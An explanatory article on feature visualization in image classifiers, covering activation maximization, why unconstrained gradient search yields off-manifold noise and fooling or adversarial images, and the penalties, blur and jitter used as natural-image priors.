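# Off-manifold inputs and natural-image priors in feature visualization

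## Searching for the input a network responds to most

Feature visualization is a family of methods for studying what a part of an artificial neural network responds to. A researcher chooses the part, such as one neuron in a network that classifies photographs, and a computer alters an image step by step to increase the neuron's response as much as possible. The resulting image is evidence about what the neuron detects. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) compares the method to a 1950s experiment in which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat many images while recording from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired for bars of light at particular positions and angles.

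A researcher could also search a large photo collection for the images that activate the neuron most. But photographs contain many things at once. If the top photographs all show a bird on a branch, nobody can tell from them whether the neuron responds to the bird or to the branch. Building an image from scratch helps separate what causes the response from what merely accompanies the cause, because a feature appears in the image only if it raises the response. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert that popularized the term, gives this as a main reason to synthesize images.

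*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the search and named it activation maximization, using small networks trained on handwritten digits and 12×12-pixel patches of natural images. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied it to a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Feature visualization is the use of activation maximization to show people what a part of a network responds to.

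### Activations, class scores and two kinds of gradient

An image enters a network as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel. A 224-by-224-pixel colour image is a list of 150,528 numbers. The network passes this list through successive layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers that reach it by its own weights, adds up the products and adds a constant. Erhan and colleagues call this sum the neuron's activation; other authors use the result of one more simple operation, such as replacing negative sums with zero. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images in the 2010s, repeat the same neuron at every position in the image, and the full set of copies is called a channel. Researchers can search for an image that maximizes the activation of a single neuron or a whole channel.

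The last layer of a classifier has one neuron for each category. The activation of the "bell pepper" neuron is the class score for bell pepper. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. A category's probability can therefore rise because its own score rises or because other scores fall. For example, if a classifier has only two categories, with scores of 5 and 3, softmax gives the leading category a probability of about 88%. If the other score falls to 0, that probability rises above 99%, although the leading score is still 5.

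Simonyan and colleagues maximized the raw class score because the softmax probability of a class can also be raised by lowering the scores of other classes. They found the images less striking when they maximized the probability instead. Olah and his co-authors also got better-looking images from raw scores, but they suggest another possible explanation, that softmax is hard to optimize through. A drawback of raw scores is that the image may not show what is distinctive about the chosen neuron. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image with a high score for "hartebeest" is likely to have a high score for "impala" as well, since the two antelopes look alike.

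The computer uses a gradient to find which changes would raise any of these numbers. The gradient of a quantity with respect to a list of numbers is another list of the same length, and each entry gives the rate at which the quantity changes as the matching number increases slightly. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights. The images and their correct labels stay fixed, a cost function measures how wrong the network's answers are, and the computer repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the cost, across the whole training set.

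Activation maximization keeps the trained weights fixed and changes the image instead. The computer takes the gradient of the activation with respect to the input, and each entry of that gradient gives the effect of brightening or darkening one colour at one pixel. Backpropagation, which works backwards through the network's arithmetic one layer at a time, computes both this gradient and the one used to train the weights. Zemel notes in the lecture slides *Interpretability* that ordinary training could compute the input gradient from the same graph of calculations but never uses it.

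### The objective and the climb

Write a(x) for the activation that an image x produces. The goal is the image with the highest activation:

x* = argmax a(x)

No formula gives this image directly, because a deep network's activation is a complicated function of its input, with many separate peaks. The computer settles for climbing from wherever it starts. At each step it replaces the image with a slightly altered one:

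x ← x + η∇a(x)

Here ∇a(x) is the gradient with respect to the input, and the step size η is a small positive number that the researcher sets by trial.

An example with two pixels shows how the rule works. Suppose a neuron's activation is three times the first pixel minus the second. The gradient is then (3, −1), so the rule brightens the first pixel and darkens the second. If the random starting image is (0.2, 0.5), the activation starts at 0.1. With η = 0.1, each step adds 0.3 to the first pixel and subtracts 0.1 from the second. The first step gives the image (0.5, 0.4) and an activation of 1.1, the second gives (0.8, 0.3) and 2.1, and the third gives (1.1, 0.2) and 3.1. The first pixel now exceeds 1, the brightest value a screen can show if 0 is black, and the rule would keep increasing it without limit.

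The earliest papers dealt with this runaway growth. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after every step so that its size (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) stayed equal to the average for their dataset. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted a penalty proportional to the square of that size from the class score. Both methods keep the pixel values from growing without limit, but neither requires the image to look like anything recognizable.

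In a real network the gradient changes as the image changes, so the computer must recalculate it at every step, but the code is still short. In his course slides *Optimizing inputs*, Fleuret starts with faint random noise and raises the "paper towel" score of VGG16, a well-known convolutional network, over 250 steps. He adds a penalty on fine detail and uses an update rule that adapts the step size for each pixel. Other authors stop when the activation reaches a chosen level or hardly rises any more.

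The starting point could in principle determine which peak the climb reaches. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starting points for each neuron and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern. Nguyen and colleagues later reported the same tendency in larger networks. They treat it as a defect, because when a neuron responds to several different things, the search will find only one of them.

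The basic method has changed little since 2009. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses the same objective and update on both convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer design that cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other. Most of the work in between has gone into improving the images, because unrestrained gradient ascent on raw pixels usually produces high-frequency noise that activates the network very strongly but is unrecognizable to people.

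### Feature visualization and adversarial examples

The input gradient can also be used to make a network misclassify an image. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified photograph that would produce a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel within its permitted range. They found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and named the altered images adversarial examples. They made AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, label a varied set of photographs "ostrich". The changes averaged about 0.0065 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and were barely visible.

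Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the procedure to a single step. They computed the gradient of the training cost with respect to the image and moved every pixel value by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. In their best-known picture ε is 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record.

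Fleuret's slides show a slower version, in which the computer changes the image at each step to increase the loss for the correct answer. AlexNet's label for a photograph of a Weimaraner, a breed of dog, changes to "Labrador retriever" after two steps, "brush kangaroo" after five and "sundial" after seven, where it stays. The total change is about 1% of the image's magnitude. Fleuret also sampled 1,000 random changes twice as large, and none altered the label, so the direction of the change matters far more than its size.

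Feature visualization and adversarial attacks both change an input by gradient ascent while holding the network's weights fixed. An attack starts from a real photograph that the network gets right and must stay so close to it that no viewer notices the change. Feature visualization usually starts from noise or a blank image and can move any distance from it, subject at most to a limit on the image's overall magnitude. The attacker wants the network to make an error, while the person making a visualization wants to learn something about the network and gains little if the result is unreadable.

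These differences lie in how people set up the optimization and what they want from it, and some cases fall in between. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used plain activation maximization, starting from the average of all ImageNet photographs plus a little noise and optimizing the image until an AlexNet-type network gave the target category a probability of 99.99%. Most of the images were unrecognizable, so they failed as visualizations, but they revealed a serious error in the classifier. Olah and colleagues go further and describe the results of unconstrained search as adversarial examples.

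### Natural images, generative models and policies

Researchers treat photographs as draws from a probability distribution over all possible arrays of pixels to explain why some images look real and others do not. This natural-image distribution is extremely concentrated. Pixels chosen at random almost never form a meaningful picture, which *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) lists among the standard reasons for believing the manifold hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, natural images lie on or near a thin, low-dimensional region of pixel space called the image manifold. Similarly, a crumpled sheet of paper fills hardly any of the room it is in, and describing a position on the sheet takes two numbers even though the room has three dimensions.

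For example, one small dataset has 698 grey pictures of a single sculpted face, each 64×64 pixels, which vary only in the camera's position (two numbers) and the lighting (one). Each picture is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, but three numbers should be enough to identify it. Estimating the number of dimensions from the pictures alone is harder. In *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), eight methods gave answers between 3.5 and 25.7, though six fell below 6. For ImageNet, *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) cites an estimate of 25 to 40 dimensions, far fewer than the 150,528 numbers in a typical input.

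The manifold is also curved. As *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) points out, the pixel-by-pixel average of two photographs is not itself a photograph, so a straight line between two real images passes through unrealistic ones. Brown (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, disputed the simple form of the hypothesis, finding that common image datasets fit a collection of separate manifolds with different dimensions better than a single one. In either form, an input far from natural data is off-manifold, whatever score a network gives it. The noise images from an unrestrained search are off-manifold in this sense.

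A classifier contains no estimate of how likely an image is. It gives the probability of a label once the image is there, and it will give one for noise too. A generative model approximates the distribution of the data itself, so that people can draw new samples from it. Three types matter most here:

- A generative adversarial network, or GAN, contains a generator, which turns a list of random numbers (the latent code) into an image. A second network learns to tell these images from real ones, and the generator learns to defeat it.
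- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from noisy images. To make a new image, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time.
- A language model does for text what the other two do for images. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment; the computer draws one, appends it and repeats.

In a 2014 paper, Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a generative model could help against fooling images, because it could identify an image as improbable and the classifier's confidence could then be given less weight. They could not test this because the generative models of the time did not scale to data like ImageNet.

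Generative models now also serve as policies. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions, a policy is a rule that assigns to each situation an action, or a set of probabilities from which the system draws one. A language model that answers questions is a policy whose situation is the text so far and whose action is the next word. A diffusion model that produces motor commands for a robot is also a policy. Developers commonly train such policies further so that their outputs score highly, often according to a second network trained to predict human ratings.

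Further training a policy toward a higher score usually changes the policy's weights, whereas activation maximization optimizes an individual input directly. But both raise a number that a trained network computes, and if the network scoring the policy resembles an image classifier, some of its highest scores may go to outputs unlike anything in its training data. This raises the question of what keeps a search for high activation near real images, since unconstrained optimization moves away from them. It also raises the question of whether the same method would constrain a policy's outputs if the policy draws them from a generative model's learned distribution while its developers optimize it toward a score.

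## Why unconstrained search ends in high-frequency noise

Plain gradient ascent on an image's pixels quickly raises the chosen activation and fills the image with fine, speckled patterns. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, and a wave's spatial frequency is the number of times it repeats across the image. A gradual change from bright sky to dark ground has a low frequency. Stripes that alternate between light and dark at every pixel have the highest frequency an image can hold, which is 112 repetitions across a 224-pixel image.

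The problem persists in newer networks than those where researchers first found it. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which searches for images that match a concept such as "car" or "horse" inside a network, reports that the naive search often produces high-frequency artifacts similar to those in adversarial examples. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) reports that the images also tend to lack consistent global structure. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* stated that the cause of these patterns was not fully understood. Later evidence points to several causes that act together.

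### Training never penalizes a high score on an unreal image

A classifier's training loss depends only on the labels the network gives to training photographs. If the network gives a patch of television static a 99% probability of being a lion, the loss does not change, because the training set contains no static. Fleuret notes in his slides that a sample that maximizes a score trained only to separate classes need not be realistic.

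Suppose a single measurement separates cats from dogs, with cats near −1 and dogs near +1. A network that sets the dog score to five times the measurement will classify them very well. It will also give a score of 500 to an input that measures 100, although no dog measures anywhere near that. The score keeps rising in the direction away from cats, while the dogs lie close to the boundary. Nguyen and colleagues offered this as their leading explanation in 2014. They argued that in a high-dimensional space, the region a classifier assigns to a category may be much larger than the region its training examples occupy, and that images deep inside the classifier's region may get very confident labels while resembling no photograph.

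To score highly, an image also needs only the features that distinguish a category from the others. Nguyen and colleagues found that their unrecognizable "starfish" image contained the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and their "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. Many images repeated one motif, and erasing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. If the network had learned the overall structure of objects, adding endless buttons to a remote control should have lowered its confidence. The researchers concluded that such networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than overall structure.

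### Natural images contain little fine detail

The training objective explains why the result need not look real, and the statistics of photographs help explain why it is speckled. The power of a wave is the square of its strength, and in natural images the average power falls roughly as the inverse square of the frequency. By this rule, waves that repeat 100 times across a picture have one ten-thousandth of the power, and one hundredth of the strength, of waves that repeat once. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compared this rule with the spectrum of CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten categories.

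A linear example with two directions shows what follows. Let c be the amount of some coarse pattern in an image and f the amount of some fine pattern, and suppose the network computes

score = 1·c + 5·f

Across natural images, the amount of the coarse pattern, c, varies by about 1, and the amount of the fine pattern, f, varies by about 0.01. The fine pattern changes the score by only about 0.05 on these images, so the score depends almost entirely on the coarse pattern. But an unconstrained search can change f by any amount, and raising f by 1 adds 5 to the score.

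The gradient of this score is (1, 5). A step of length 1 along it increases c by 0.20 and f by 0.98. The score rises by 5.1, and the fine pattern contributes 4.9 of that. The coarse part of the image is still within its normal range, but the fine part is now about 98 times as strong as in a typical photograph. The image is far off-manifold after one step, and a viewer would see mostly fine texture.

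Training does little to correct the large weight on f, because deleting that weight would change the score of a typical photograph by only about 0.05, enough to move a probability of 88% by half a percentage point. A weight's gradient is also proportional to the input it multiplies, so the correction for the fine weight is typically a hundred times smaller than for the coarse one. Much of the fine weight's random starting value can therefore survive training.

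The weight might also be large for a good reason. Zhu and Cangelosi cite earlier work in which networks generalized well partly by using high-frequency features that people may not recognize. If fine texture helps to tell two categories apart, the network has learned a true regularity, and the search exaggerates it a hundredfold. The resulting noise would look much the same whether it came from a leftover of training or from a feature the network uses on real photographs.

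### Checkerboards from striding and pooling

The network's design also adds high frequencies. A convolutional network applies a small square of weights, called the kernel, at positions separated by a fixed number of pixels, called the stride. These networks commonly shrink the image several times, often with a stride of 2, which halves its width and height. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient at each position by each weight in the kernel and passes the result back to the pixel under that weight.

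*Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) works through a case with a 16×16 image, a stride of 2 and a kernel whose rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The quantity to increase is the total of all the outputs. Every pixel falls inside exactly one window, so its gradient is the one weight that multiplies it. A 4×4 corner of the gradient looks like this:

```
 1   1   1   1
 1  −1   1  −1
 1   1   1   1
 1  −1   1  −1
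```

When a 2×2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 is applied with a stride of 2, gradient ascent on the sum of its outputs brightens three pixels in each block of four and darkens the fourth, whatever the image shows. With a stride of 1, every pixel away from the edges would have the same gradient, 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, because each weight would multiply it once.

A stride can create a pattern even if all the weights are equal. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, traced the effect to kernels whose width is not a multiple of the stride. If the kernel is three pixels wide and the stride is 2, pixels along a row fall alternately inside two windows and one. In two dimensions the counts multiply:

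```
4  2  4  2
2  1  2  1
4  2  4  2
2  1  2  1
```

Some pixels therefore get four times the gradient of others. Odena et al. point out that the network's output then depends much more on some pixels than on their neighbours, for no good reason.

Pooling, another way to shrink an image, replaces each small block of values with one number. Max pooling keeps the largest value, so in a 2×2 block the whole gradient goes to the pixel with that value, whereas average pooling would give each pixel a quarter. Odena and his co-authors suspected that max pooling caused the less regular speckle they saw alongside the checkerboards.

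In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gradient's strength lies at each frequency in ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network. The high-frequency share jumped at each max-pooling operation between the network's main blocks, and it was clearly lower in a version with average pooling. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so some of the noise must come from the architecture alone.

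This explanation has limits, since Muzellec and colleagues report consistent results for a vision transformer, which has no max pooling, although cutting an image into patches is itself a strided operation. They also found that a gradient with its high frequencies removed predicted the effect of small image changes on the network's output almost as well as the full gradient did. Much of the fine structure in a gradient may therefore have little to do with what the network computes, but a search adds it to the image again at every step. When Odena and his co-authors kept the image in one position throughout such a search, the artifacts were severe. Moving the image between steps reduced them, and random shifts have become a standard remedy.

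### Raising a probability and raising a score

A category's softmax probability, unlike its raw score, can rise because other scores fall, and the gradient shows how this happens during a search. Write z for a class score and p for a probability, with c for the chosen category. The gradient of the logarithm of the probability is

∇ log p(c) = ∇z(c) − Σ p(j) ∇z(j)

where the sum runs over all categories j. A step along this gradient raises the chosen score and lowers a weighted average of all the scores.

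Suppose a network has 1,000 categories and starts with equal scores for all of them, so each has a probability of 0.1%. For the chosen category to reach 99.99%, its score must be about 16.1 higher than the others. The search can raise that score by 16.1, lower the other 999 by 16.1, or do some of each. An image that mainly lowers the other scores need not show anything typical of the chosen category.

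Late in the search, as the probability approaches 1, its gradient shrinks toward zero and the search stalls, however odd the image looks. The raw score has no such maximum and can keep rising until the pixels reach their limits. Neither quantity measures realism, so the choice between them affects which unrealistic image the search finds more than whether it finds one.

The rival explanation for the poorer images, that softmax is hard to optimize through, also has some mathematical support. Without the logarithm, the gradient of the probability is p(c) times the expression above, so at a starting probability of 0.1% it is a thousand times smaller. Taking logarithms removes that factor. *Feature Visualization* reports that an equivalent reformulation seemed no better than raw probabilities, which counts against the rival explanation, though the paper does not present this as a controlled test.

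### Fooling images in 2014

The best-known demonstration that networks can confidently label unreal images used models that are now dated. Nguyen and colleagues tested LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and a version of AlexNet whose top prediction was wrong for 42.6% of ImageNet test images. The experiments are still informative because two of their three search methods never computed a gradient.

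Those two methods were evolutionary. Each kept the best image found so far for every category, picked one of these images at random, altered it randomly, and showed the result to the network. If the network gave the altered image a higher probability for any category than it had given that category's stored image, the altered image replaced the stored one. A single run therefore searched for images for all 1,000 ImageNet categories at once.

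The direct encoding stored each pixel value as a separate number, starting from random noise. The pattern-based encoding stored a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. A random change to that network alters the whole picture in an orderly way, so the images tend to have symmetry and repetition. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had already used this encoding to breed recognizable pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to get recognizable pictures too.

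| Network and encoding | Generations | Median confidence in the target category |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits), direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits), pattern-based | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet), direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet), pattern-based | 5,000 | 88.11% |

None of the digit images looked like the digits in the training set. On ImageNet, the direct encoding did poorly for most categories, but for 45 categories it produced images that AlexNet labelled with at least 99% confidence. The median confidence for pattern-based images was similar to AlexNet's confidence on natural photographs.

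Checkerboard gradients cannot explain these results, since the evolutionary search used only the network's outputs. Different kinds of search find high-scoring unreal images. The pattern-based images are regular designs with clean shapes, so high-frequency noise is only one form of off-manifold input. The static in the directly encoded images is weaker evidence about what the network responds to, because that search began with static and altered the pixels independently.

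Some of the images fooled more than one network. Of the images evolved against one AlexNet, 64% got the same top label from a second AlexNet that differed only in its random starting weights, but both networks were more than 99% confident for only 6%. Averaging the outputs of three differently designed networks did not prevent fooling. After 4,000 generations, the search had found images that scored at least 90% on the averaged output for 231 categories.

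The researchers then tried to remove the weakness by retraining. They added the fooling images to the training set as an extra category, trained a new network and ran the evolutionary search against it. For digits, they repeated this through 15 networks, until fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, and the search still found new ones that scored 99.99%.

Retraining the ImageNet network with 9,000 pattern-based images as a 1,001st "fooling" category reduced the median confidence that evolution could reach from 88.1% to 11.7%. The researchers suspect that pattern-based images are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. The retrained network also placed 45 of 70 recognizable PicBreeder pictures in the fooling category, although it had never seen images like them. It had learned to detect the general style of the encoding that produced the patterns, rather than unreal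 images in general.

### Measuring the region a network accepts

Nguyen and colleagues argued that a classifier's regions are far larger than the data, but did not measure them. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) estimated their size by restricting gradient search to random slices of image space and noting how many dimensions a slice needed before the search could reach a 50% probability for a chosen category. The idea is that a slice and a flat region tend to meet when their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the whole space. In three dimensions, for example, a random line will almost certainly cross an infinite plane but miss another random line.

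A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. For a network with over 90% accuracy, random slices of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to reach a confident label for every category, which implies that each category's region has more than 3,000 effective dimensions. A search can thus succeed by moving in a small number of random directions, without coming near the image manifold.

Salvatore and colleagues returned to the question with a different method in a March 2026 preprint. They defined a network's perceptual manifold for a category as the set of all images that the network assigns to that category with a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they started from uniform random noise, climbed the gradient of the category's log-probability, kept each pixel between 0 and 1, and stopped once the probability passed 0.9.

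They estimated the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variance λ of the samples along each of their main directions:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If the samples vary equally in three directions, the ratio is 3. In the coarse and fine pattern example above, the variances are 1 and 0.0001, and the ratio is almost exactly 1 because natural images hardly vary in the fine direction. The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which become more alike as the dimension grows. It underestimates high dimensions unless the number of samples is extremely large.

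On CIFAR-10, a standard network's regions had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of 3,072, and the neighbour method gave at least 500. For photographs of a single category, the two measures gave about 10 and 20. On ImageNet, where the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.8 and tested nine categories, a standard ResNet-50 gave more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs of one category. The researchers call this gap "exponential misalignment" because a region's volume typically grows exponentially with its dimension. Samples from the standard CIFAR-10 networks had a flat spectrum, like white noise, without the decline that photographs show at high frequencies.

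The paper argues that a region with so many dimensions must pass close to every image, including real photographs, and that this is why adversarial examples exist. Its simplified model treats the region as a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid contains the term (D − d)/6, since the squared difference between two random pixel values averages 1/6. For CIFAR-10, the average squared distance is about 500 when d is small and about 50 when the ellipsoid fills the space.

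They tested the argument on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of resistance to adversarial attack. The networks ranged from a standard one that attacks always defeat to one that withstands them on at least 71% of test images. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional regions, and random images were farther from those regions. The regions of the most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250. A few categories in these networks had much lower values, such as 80 for deer in one network, and there the search from noise ended in recognizable animals, which is unusual without a natural-image prior.

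A million images of pure random noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 in the CIFAR-10 space and about 130,800 in the ImageNet space. These values are below the number of dimensions in each space because a finite sample lowers the estimate. The figures for standard networks are nearly the same, which mainly shows that almost any noise image needs only a slight change for such a network to accept it. But the participation ratio measures how widely the samples spread, and it can exceed the number of coordinates needed to locate them. For example, points around a circle have a ratio of 2, although one number fixes each point's position.

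The comparison with people is also uneven, because the figure of about 20 comes from photographs, not from a test of which images people would accept. A person would still call a cat photograph a cat if faint random noise were added, and that noise can vary in every dimension.

The causal argument holds only in the simplified model, and the evidence from real networks is a correlation. Fort and colleagues had found nearly the opposite pattern among ordinary networks, where those with higher-dimensional regions were more accurate and more resistant to random noise and other common distortions. Those distortions are not deliberate attacks, so both findings can be true, but together they make it hard to use dimension alone as a measure of how poor a network's vision is. Nobody had trained any of the 18 networks specifically to shrink these regions, so it is unknown whether doing so would make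 a network robust.

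## Penalties, jitter and image parameterizations

A classifier gives high scores to many unreal images, so a researcher who wants a readable picture must add something to the search that favours natural-looking images. A natural-image prior is any such addition. Some priors are generative models trained on photographs, but the priors in this section need no trained generator. They are penalties given by short formulas, random movements of the image such as jitter, or different ways of representing the image as numbers.

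*Feature Visualization* places all these methods on a scale from unrestrained search to a plain search through real photographs. Methods closer to the photograph end give more realistic results, but they also raise the risk that something in the picture comes from the prior and not from the network.

### Subtracting a penalty

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the activation, so that the search maximizes

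a(x) − λR(x)

R(x) is a number that is large for images with some unwanted property, and λ sets how much activation the search will give up to reduce it. Each step follows both gradients:

x ← x + η(∇a(x) − λ∇R(x))

In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues interpret the penalty as a prior over images. If the search maximizes the logarithm of a class probability, then −λR(x) corresponds to log p(x), the logarithm of the image's probability before its label is considered. A search without a penalty therefore treats every array of pixels as equally likely.

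The oldest penalty is L2 decay, which Simonyan and colleagues used. If R(x) is half the sum of the squared pixel values, its gradient is the image itself, and the update becomes

x ← (1 − ηλ)x + η∇a(x)

L2 decay shrinks all pixel values slightly toward zero at every step. Researchers usually subtract the average photograph beforehand, so zero is an ordinary colour. The corresponding prior p(x) is a separate Gaussian, or bell curve, for each pixel. The penalty prevents glaring colours and extreme contrast, but it does little against noise, because randomly shuffling a photograph's pixels doesn't change it.

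A penalty has to be stronger on fine patterns than on coarse ones to make the image look natural. In the earlier example, the score was c + 5f, where c is the amount of a coarse pattern and f the amount of a fine one, and in photographs f varies a hundredth as much as c. With L2 decay, the best image has c = 1/λ and f = 5/λ, so a larger λ makes the whole image fainter but leaves the fine pattern five times as strong as the coarse one. If the penalty instead divides each squared amount by its natural variance (1 for c and 0.0001 for f), the best image has c = 1/λ and f = 0.0005/λ.

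*Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) penalizes the sixth power of pixel values instead of the square. The paper reconstructs photographs from a network's internal representation, but its objective has the same form as the one in feature visualization. A pixel at twice the typical size is penalized 64 times as much as a typical one, and a pixel at half the typical size a sixty-fourth as much, so the penalty restrains extreme pixels while letting ordinary ones move almost freely. In a later version, Mahendran and Vedaldi added a hard ceiling at twice the typical size but kept the soft penalty, because pixels tended to pile up at the ceiling without it.

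### Total variation and blur

Total variation charges for differences between neighbouring pixels. For a grey image, the version that Mahendran and Vedaldi used is

R(x) = Σ [ (x(i, j+1) − x(i, j))² + (x(i+1, j) − x(i, j))² ]^(β/2)

where i and j number the rows and columns. With β = 1, this is the standard form and adds up the size of the brightness change at each pixel. Take a row of eleven pixels. A single sharp edge from 0 to 1 costs 1, and so does a smooth ramp that climbs in ten steps of 0.1. A stripe that alternates between 0 and 1 costs 10. Standard total variation therefore penalizes fine noise heavily and does not care whether a change of brightness is sharp or gradual.

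This version left isolated bright or dark spikes in the reconstructions. Pooling makes a network sample its input sparsely, and a spike at a sampled position has such a short outline that it adds little to the penalty. Setting β = 2 removed the spikes but made the images look washed out, because it favors gradual ramps over sharp edges. In the row of pixels, the sharp edge still adds 1 to the penalty, while the ramp now adds only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) extended the method to activation maximization and kept β = 2 as the default.

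Blurring the image at every step has nearly the same effect. The update is x ← r(x) + η∇a(x), where r is the blur. In the supplement to their 2014 work on fooling images, Nguyen and colleagues applied a slight Gaussian blur after each gradient step, together with L2 decay, and set the faintest fifth of the pixels to zero. The resulting images were more recognizable than those they got from plain gradient ascent.

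A simple blur replaces each pixel in a row with 0.8 of itself plus 0.1 of each neighbour. This changes pixel i by 0.1 × (x(i−1) + x(i+1) − 2x(i)), which is exactly a small step down the gradient of the β = 2 penalty. Each blur multiplies the amplitude of a wave that repeats every N pixels by 0.8 + 0.2cos(2π/N). This factor is 0.6 for a wave that repeats every two pixels and 0.996 for one that repeats every 32, so ten blurs leave 0.6% of the first wave's amplitude and 96% of the second's.

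The blur weakens all fine detail, including detail that belongs in the picture. A sharp edge with values 0, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, 0.1, 0.9, 1 after one blur and keeps spreading with each further blur unless the activation's gradient rebuilds it. A bilateral filter, which averages a pixel mainly with neighbours of similar brightness, preserves edges better, though *Feature Visualization* describes the improvement as slight.

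*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) compares several of the early penalties and reports that penalizing total variation alone gives fairly good images if the optimizer takes 100 steps to reduce total variation for each step that raises the activation. This finding comes from preliminary experiments that the paper does not show.

None of these penalties controls an image's overall layout, so the search can still repeat one motif, such as a piece of bell pepper, across it. Researchers have tried starting the search from an average of real photographs, favouring changes near the centre, and enlarging the image in stages. Nguyen and colleagues judge in their survey that these tricks help somewhat but add settings to tune.

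### Moving the image during the search

Transformation robustness requires the activation to survive small random changes to the image. The best-known version is jitter, which researchers at Google introduced in 2015. One step works as follows:

1. The computer picks a random shift, such as one pixel to the left.
2. It shifts the image, gives it to the network and calculates the gradient.
3. It shifts the gradient back by the same amount, so that each entry lines up with its own pixel again.
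4. It adds the gradient to the image, and the next step uses a new shift.

Over many steps, the image receives the average of these shifted-back gradients. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore write the objective as the expected activation over random shifts and estimate it with one shift per step.

The averaging removes patterns that striding and pooling create, because these patterns stay fixed to the network's grid. Suppose the gradient along a row always contains the stripe +1, −1, +1, −1, wherever the image lies. With no shift, the first pixel receives +1 and the second −1. With a shift of one pixel, the network produces the same stripe, but shifting the gradient back moves the stripe by one pixel, so the first pixel receives −1 and the second +1. The average of the two gradients is zero at every pixel.

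For a grid-fixed wave that repeats every N pixels, averaging shifts of 0 and 1 gives

½[cos(2πi/N) + cos(2π(i+1)/N)] = cos(π/N) · cos(2π(i+½)/N)

The result is the same wave, moved by half a pixel and multiplied by cos(π/N).

| Wave repeats every | Strength left after averaging shifts of 0 and 1 pixel |
|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 0% |
| 4 pixels | 70.7% |
| 8 pixels | 92.4% |
| 32 pixels | 99.5% |

Networks with larger strides need larger shifts. AlexNet's first layer moves its kernels four pixels at a time, so its gradient can contain a pattern that repeats every four pixels. Averaging the gradient over shifts of 0, 1, 2 and 3 pixels cancels that pattern and keeps 97.6% of the amplitude of a wave with a 32-pixel period.

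Unlike blur, jitter can preserve real edges. If the network detects an edge wherever it lies, the gradient for that edge moves with the shifted image. Shifting the gradient back returns it to the same pixels every time, so averaging the gradients over many shifts keeps it at full strength. Consistent with this, Mahendran and Vedaldi found that jitter produced larger and crisper structures when they maximized AlexNet's "tree frog" score.

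Small rotations and changes of scale extend the same idea. Rotating the image by 5° tilts every stripe and moves a pixel 100 pixels from the centre by about 8.7 pixels. This removes patterns that work only at an exact angle, such as lines that follow the rows of the pixel grid. Enlarging the image by 5% turns a two-pixel stripe into a 2.1-pixel one, so repeated stripes soon stop lining up with the grid, which removes patterns that need an exact spacing. Features that the network recognizes at slightly different angles and sizes survive. Both operations also interpolate between pixels, which blurs the image slightly.

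*Feature Visualization* reports that even small random transformations of the image during optimization are very effective. At each of 2,560 steps, its standard recipe shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5° and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels.

### Climbing in a Fourier basis

Some researchers smoothed the gradient rather than the image. High frequencies then build up slowly, but they can still form if the gradient reinforces them at every step. *Feature Visualization* identifies this smoothing as preconditioning, which means following the steepest direction under a different measure of distance.

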